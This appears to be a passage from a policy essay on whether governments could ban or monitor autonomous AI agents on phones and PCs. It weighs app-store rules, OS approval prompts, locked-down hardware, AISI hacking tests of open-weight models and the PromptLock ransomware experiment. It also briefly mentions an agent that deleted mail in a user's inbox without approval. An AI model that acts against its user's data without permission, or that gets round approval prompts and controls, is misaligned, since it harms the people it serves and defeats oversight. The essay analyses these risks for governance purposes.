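On Android, one app usually operates another through the accessibility interface, which exists for people who can't use a touchscreen in the normal way. It lets an app read the screen and press buttons for the user, so an agent can use it to operate a banking or messaging app that offers no other means of access. In October 2025, Google announced clearer wording for its rule on this, effective 28 January 2026 (Google, 2025). Its reasons were that an autonomous app could change settings without permission, bypass privacy controls and act without the user's knowledge.

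Google's rule for apps in its Play store is close to an autonomy ban. It forbids them to use the interface to "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions". Automation that follows a fixed script written by a person is still allowed, so the rule distinguishes scripts from agents, as an autonomy ban would need to. An app that asked for approval at every step might not count as autonomous, but Google also requires all automated actions to serve a "narrow and clearly understood purpose", which would be difficult for a general assistant.

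Google can enforce the rule without watching users, because developers must declare why they need the interface and get approval before their app appears in the store. Google's *Device and Network Abuse* policy would also obstruct other kinds of agent, because it bars apps from updating themselves outside the store or interfering with other apps without authorisation.

Apple offers iPhone apps no general interface for reading another app's screen and pressing its buttons, whereas Google provides one but forbids its autonomous use. Instead, iPhone developers can offer selected actions from their own apps, such as "add a calendar entry", to Siri and to Shortcuts, Apple's automation tool. Apple's review guidelines also forbid apps to download code that changes what they do.

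However, neither set of rules would stop the inbox agent, because it can connect directly to the mail company without using the mail app or the accessibility interface.

Android users can also install apps from outside the Play store, and Google's store policies don't cover those apps. Google announced in August 2025 that it would require their developers to verify their identities, starting in four countries in September 2026, but it later promised experienced users a way to install unverified apps. In the EU, Apple has to allow other app stores too. A government could turn the companies' rules into law and extend them to every store. That would probably stop most phone agents that control other apps, but it would also make things harder for disabled people whose tools need the same access. Phones are poorly suited to running local agents anyway.

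### Why PCs are different

PCs run the better local models, and their operating systems are much more permissive. On Windows, an ordinary program can start other programs, change most of the user's files and send mouse clicks to most open windows. On a Mac, a program needs the user's permission to control another program, but the user can grant it once and leave it in place. Both systems have a command line, where a few lines of text can move thousands of files. Developers, scientists and office staff rely on these freedoms every day.

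Microsoft has tried a stricter approach with Windows in S mode, which runs only apps from Microsoft's store and blocks the command line. But the owner can switch it off for free, so it only restricts people who want its protection.

A more promising idea is to make the operating system ask the user for approval. Windows already does this when a program wants administrator powers: it dims the screen and shows a prompt that ordinary programs can't click. In principle, the same kind of prompt could appear before any program deleted a file or sent a message. The agent would then be unable to click the approval button itself, and nobody would have to report anything to the authorities.

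But the operating system can't distinguish an agent from an ordinary program with certainty, so the prompts would also appear for backup software, photo organisers and scripts, and many users would soon approve them without reading them. The prompts would miss actions on remote servers, including deletions in a web mailbox, unless the operating system inspected every program's internet traffic. And the owner of a PC can turn off the existing prompts.

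### Computers that run only approved software

Enforcing any such rule would mean taking control of the operating system away from the device's owner. Games consoles already work this way. A console checks a program's digital signature before starting it, and won't run anything the manufacturer hasn't approved. People have broken into many consoles, but most owners never try.

A PC built this way could block unapproved agents, and approved programs could reject unapproved weights. Unlike a monitor, it would not need to send anyone a record of what the owner did. It would still need the kind of protected hardware and signed software that remote attestation uses, and the government or a few companies would decide what everyone could run. This would probably stop nearly all local agents among people who use a computer for browsing, office work and games, once their old machines wore out.

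Programmers, researchers, engineers and many hobbyists could not work on a computer that runs only approved software, because they need to run new code before anyone has approved it. A government would have to sell them unlocked computers, perhaps under licence, and would then know who had one but not what they did with it. These buyers are also the people most likely to run local agents today.

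## How much harm could undetected local agents do?

Every control examined so far would leave some local agents running. Most would probably do too little damage to justify monitoring a billion computers. The exception would be an agent that could cause a catastrophe from a personal computer, and nobody has good evidence of how likely such an agent is.

### Reasons to expect little harm

The strongest open-weight models don't fit on household machines, and the open-weight models that do fit are months behind the frontier. A home agent may also run short of computing power. Since late 2024, developers have improved results partly by letting models compute for longer on each task, for example by reasoning at length before answering. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. A data centre can supply that much for a difficult task,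 but a gaming PC would take a very long time.

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), a report that has not been formally peer reviewed, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that this trend toward more inference per task makes open-weight models somewhat less important. Free weights save a user little money if most of the cost is in running the model. If each task needs 100 times as much inference, the same chips can do only a hundredth as many tasks.

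His argument holds if developers spend most of their extra computing power running models after release, while the abilities that training produces stay near the level of GPT-5 or improve slowly. But developers can also let a model reason at length and then train a new model on the results. The new model's weights then contain the ability, and if the developer publishes them, a home user gets it without the long computation. DeepSeek did something like this in early 2025, when it trained small Llama and Qwen models on the output of its much larger R1. The rapid improvement of laptop-sized models since then suggests that much ability still ends up in the weights.

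Ord also makes an exception for people who need only a few very good results, such as someone looking for information about biological weapons. If a home PC normally spends one minute on a question, using 10,000 times as much inference would take about a week. That is too slow for a business with thousands of customers but tolerable for someone with a single question. Extra inference doesn't always help, though. It works best on tasks with many steps or with answers that a program can check, and performance often stops improving after a while.

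The autonomy ban would also be less effective against deliberate harm than it might seem. Someone could attack a company with a local agent and approve every step himself, committing other crimes but not breaking the ban. The ban can therefore reduce harm only where requiring a person's approval would make a difference, either because the person would notice a mistake or because approving every step would take too long.

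### The British comparison of hacking ability

The best evidence on how dangerous open-weight models are comes from tests of their hacking ability. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for earlier closed models (ones whose weights the developer keeps secret) that performed about as well.

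The first test consisted of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. Their difficulty ranged from suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience to suitable for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

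The second test was closer to a real attack. Each model had to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled, and got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

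AISI estimated from these results that the lag is 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It considers the network test weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long job.

These figures don't show what an agent on a gaming PC can do. GLM-5.2 needs far more memory than a household machine has. Even if it fitted, a PC generating 35 tokens a second would need 33 days to write 100 million tokens. Much of that total is probably text the model reads, which is faster than writing, so a real run would be shorter. The simulated network also had no defenders and no security software to raise an alarm. However, AISI didn't try to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

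AISI warns against inferring anything about other abilities from its hacking tests. A model that is four months behind at hacking could be much further behind, or closer, at biology or persuasion. The tests also don't predict whether future open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that AISI saw in two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026. A later result suggests that this may take a while. The Decoder reported that AISI and its American counterpart found Kimi K3 to be better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models at writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw.

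### PromptLock

An attacker may not need a model that strong. In August 2025, the security company ESET (2025) announced PromptLock, the first known AI-powered ransomware (malware that locks or steals a victim's files and demands payment). PromptLock used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that takes up about 10 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, so it fits on many laptops.

PromptLock contained plain-language instructions instead of the finished attack code found in ordinary ransomware. It sent these instructions to the model and ran the scripts that the model wrote. The scripts differed each time, which makes them harder for antivirus software to recognise. PromptLock needed no human approval between the first step and the ransom note, so it was the kind of agent that an autonomy ban would forbid.

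But it had not attacked anyone. Researchers at New York University had built it as an experiment and uploaded it to VirusTotal, a website that checks files for malware, without clearly marking where it came from. According to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, the ransomware did not work outside the laboratory.

*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) also left out much of what makes ransomware difficult. It assumed that the attacker was already inside the victim's computer. Its program did not try to gain extra privileges, hide from security software or spread to other networks, and the paper did not study how an attacker would collect the ransom. PromptLock therefore shows that a small model could run the middle part of an attack by August 2025, but it provides no evidence about how much damage such attacks do.

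The experiment also shows that some attacks need little inference. A complete run took about 23,000 tokens, according to iTnews. At 35 tokens a second, a home PC could generate that many in about 11 minutes. Ord's argument doesn't apply to a task this small, although it may well apply to the network attack in AISI's test, where each model could use more than 4,000 times as many tokens.

The researchers used open-weight models partly because a commercial provider would have blocked their requests or closed their account. But as Infosecurity Magazine explained, the model ran on a separate server, not on the victim's machine, so the malware had to contact it over the network. The victim's security team could notice or block that connection, even if nobody was watching the attacker's PC.

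### Reasons to expect serious harm

AI abilities spread quickly to home PCs. If Osman is right that a single gaming card will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027, and if that includes hacking, home PCs will then be able to hack roughly as well as Opus 4.5 could in November 2025. Copies of such a model are free and nobody can recall them, which is why AISI calls the risk of misuse persistent and irreversible.

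Many attempts can also make up for a weak agent. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking into any given small company. In 10,000 attempts, it would succeed about ten times. If each attempt took 36 actions and a person spent eight seconds approving each action, the approvals alone would take 800 hours. A criminal who obeyed the autonomy ban could hardly run such a campaign, so an effective ban would do the most good against attacks of this kind.

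AI has already helped at least one propaganda outlet publish more. *Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes a study of a Russian-backed outlet that began using GPT-3, a model much weaker than those that now run on a laptop. After the switch, the outlet published 2.4 times as many articles a day, and they were as persuasive as before. GPT-3 ran on OpenAI's servers, so the company could in principle have cut the outlet off, which would be impossible with a local model.

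But copies of one model tend to fail at the same point. If a model can't get past step 11 of an attack, a thousand copies running on separate PCs may all get stuck there. Agents that divide up the work or share what they have learned might do better than any of them alone. AISI's comparison doesn't cover that possibility, so it can't show how dangerous a large group of weak agents would be.

### Tolerating some evasion

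One policy would be to accept that some people will run banned agents and to concentrate on limiting the damage. Bahrad Sokhansanj, an engineer and lawyer at Drexel University, thinks that monitoring personal computers would be impractical and would violate individual rights. He proposes mostly voluntary measures for local AI:

- Open-source communities would develop standards for labelling AI-generated content and would enforce them through reputation and peer review.
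- An optional safety program on the user's device would stop a model that crossed limits the user had set, unless she expressly allowed it to continue.
- Developers and users would watch public software projects for dangerous models and tools.
- People who took verifiable precautions would get legal protection from liability for harm that they could not reasonably have foreseen.

The safety program is like the approval button on Tuesday, except that the user chooses whether to have it. It could prevent accidents such as the one in Summer Yue's inbox. None of the four measures would stop someone who wants to cause harm, and Sokhansanj presents them only as a starting point.

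They also do little to protect the people an agent might attack. For that, AISI points to advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that organisations should get basic security right and use AI in their defences. The lag between closed and open models gives organisations time to do this, since they can use the best closed models to find their own weaknesses before attackers have anything as good. The New York University researchers recommend watching for unusual access to sensitive files and controlling connections to AI services.

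Such defences work whether the attacker uses a local agent, a hosted one or no AI at all, and they don't require access to anyone else's computer. But potential victims have to pay for them, and a dentist's office can't defend itself as well as a bank. The law can encourage them to improve their security. Sokhansanj mentions that in Ohio, organisations with reasonable security can avoid liability for data breaches, although critics say such laws can end up just shielding powerful companies. Better security doesn't help against propaganda, which targets people's opinions.

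### How copyright law dealt with copying at home

Copyright law had a similar problem when tape recorders became common, because people copied music at home, where rightsholders could not see them. In Germany, the music rights society GEMA wanted buyers of tape recorders to identify themselves. The Federal Court of Justice refused to require this in 1964, partly because checking what the buyers recorded would have meant intruding into their homes.

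The next year Germany introduced a levy on recording equipment, the "appliance levy" (Dietz 1990, *Letter from the Federal Republic of Germany*). The law allowed private copying, and rightsholders received a share of the money from sales of equipment and, later, blank cassettes. Other countries followed, as Hugenholtz recounts in *The Story of the Tape Recorder and the History of Copyright Levies*. But in 2018 a Munich court held that a service that recorded songs from online radio for its customers could not rely on the private copying exception, according to TorrentFreak.

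A government could treat agents similarly by enforcing the autonomy ban against companies that run agents for others, leaving private users alone, and charging a small levy on powerful hardware to pay for security or compensate victims. If Americans replaced one in six of their 70 million AI-capable PCs each year, a $10 levy on each new one would raise about $117 million a year.

The comparison with home copying works for harm that is common, small and easy to express in money. A songwriter loses a little income from each copied tape, and a levy can replace it. Money can't undo the release of medical records or a death in a hospital whose computers have stopped working. Copyright law also has no lasting solution to home copying. *How The Spread Of Local AI Models Makes Copyright Enforcement Harder* (Moody, 2026) argues that the EU's 2019 copyright directive was based on the assumption that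 people would share material through a few large platforms, and that there is no easy way to police what they make with local models.

### Treating a single failure as unacceptable

Tolerating some undetected agents makes no sense if one of them could kill a million people. Bostrom's argument for surveillance starts from such cases.

The monitor would have to be almost perfect, though. Suppose 100,000 banned agents each have a one-in-ten-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. Without any controls, a catastrophe would be almost certain within the year. The monitor in the earlier example missed 50,500 agents, so the chance would still be 99%. If it missed only 1,000, the chance would be about 10%. To get the chance below 1%, the government would have to stop 99.9% of the agents, including those whose users were trying hard to hide them.

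Biology is the most plausible source of such a catastrophe. Sokhansanj points out that Evo, a 7-billion-parameter model that generates DNA sequences, can run on a good desktop PC. When he wrote, nobody had reported real use of generative AI to make harmful biological material. Someone trying to make it would still need materials and laboratory work, and could personally approve each of the model's steps. Restricting the knowledge built into models, or checking orders for synthetic DNA, would therefore address the danger more directly than an autonomy ban.

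### Does surveillance prevent more harm than it causes?

Both policies rely on an estimate of expected harm, whether or not their supporters put it into numbers:

> expected harm per year = number of agents × chance that each causes serious harm × size of that harm

Surveillance is worthwhile only if it prevents more than it costs:

> expected harm × share that surveillance prevents > yearly cost of surveillance

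Someone who calls a single failure unacceptable is in effect assuming that it would do enormous harm. An estimate of that harm should count only what would not happen without the agent. If a criminal would otherwise do the same damage with ordinary ransomware, stopping his agent prevents no harm.

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose again that there are 1 billion PCs and 100,000 banned agents. Each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of causing serious harm, which costs $100,000 on average, about what a successful attack might cost a small company. That makes 100 incidents and $10 million of harm a year. If surveillance prevents half of it, the benefit is $5 million. If surveillance costs $10 per PC for software, reviewers and false alarms, the total is $10 billion, without putting any price on lost privacy. The next table changes one input at a time:

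| Input changed | Harm prevented per year | More than $10 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5 million | No |
| Surveillance prevents all of the harm | $10 million | No |
| 10 million agents (1 in 100 PCs) | $500 million | No |
| Every agent causes serious harm | $5 billion | No |
| Each incident costs $200 million | $10 billion | Equal |
| Each incident costs $1 billion | $50 billion | Yes |

The size of the harm determines the answer because the other inputs have limits. Neither the share of harm that surveillance prevents nor the chance that an agent causes harm can exceed 100%. Surveillance could still prevent $50 billion of damage at only $100,000 per incident if there were 10 million agents, each with a one-in-ten chance of causing harm. But that would mean a million serious incidents a year, and victims would report many of them to the government, which could wait for that evidence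 before installing anything on people's computers.

A catastrophe is different because waiting for evidence could be fatal. Suppose the worst case would cost $10 trillion, there are 100,000 agents, and surveillance prevents half of the risk. Surveillance would justify its $10 billion cost if each agent had at least a one-in-50-million chance per year of causing the catastrophe, which works out to one catastrophe every 500 years on average. If the chance were one in 5 billion, surveillance would prevent only $100 million of expected harm, a hundredth of its cost. No experiment or historical record can distinguish between those two probabilities, so people who disagree about them can reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

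It is also generous to assume that surveillance would stop half of the people planning mass murder, because they are more likely than others to avoid the monitor. If it stopped only one in twenty, the chance per agent would have to be ten times higher, one in 5 million, to justify the same cost.

Anyone who counts very small chances of disaster as a reason for surveillance also has to count the small chance that surveillance causes one. If there were a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that a hostile state or a future government would abuse the monitor and do $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage would add $10 billion to the yearly cost of surveillance, doubling it.
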